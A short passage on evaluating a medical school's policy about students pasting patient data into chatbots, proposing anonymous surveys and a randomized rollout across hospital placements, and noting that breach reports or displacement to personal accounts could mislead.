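A school could test its own policy fairly easily. It could survey students anonymously about their use of patient data in chatbots, introduce the policy in a randomly chosen half of its hospital placements, and repeat the survey three months later. The other placements would keep the existing privacy rules until the second survey was finished. Counting reported breaches instead would be misleading, because a threatening policy could reduce reports without reducing how often students paste patient data into chatbots.

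If the second survey showed that people were pasting less patient data into the school's system but more into personal accounts, the policy would have made that data less safe.
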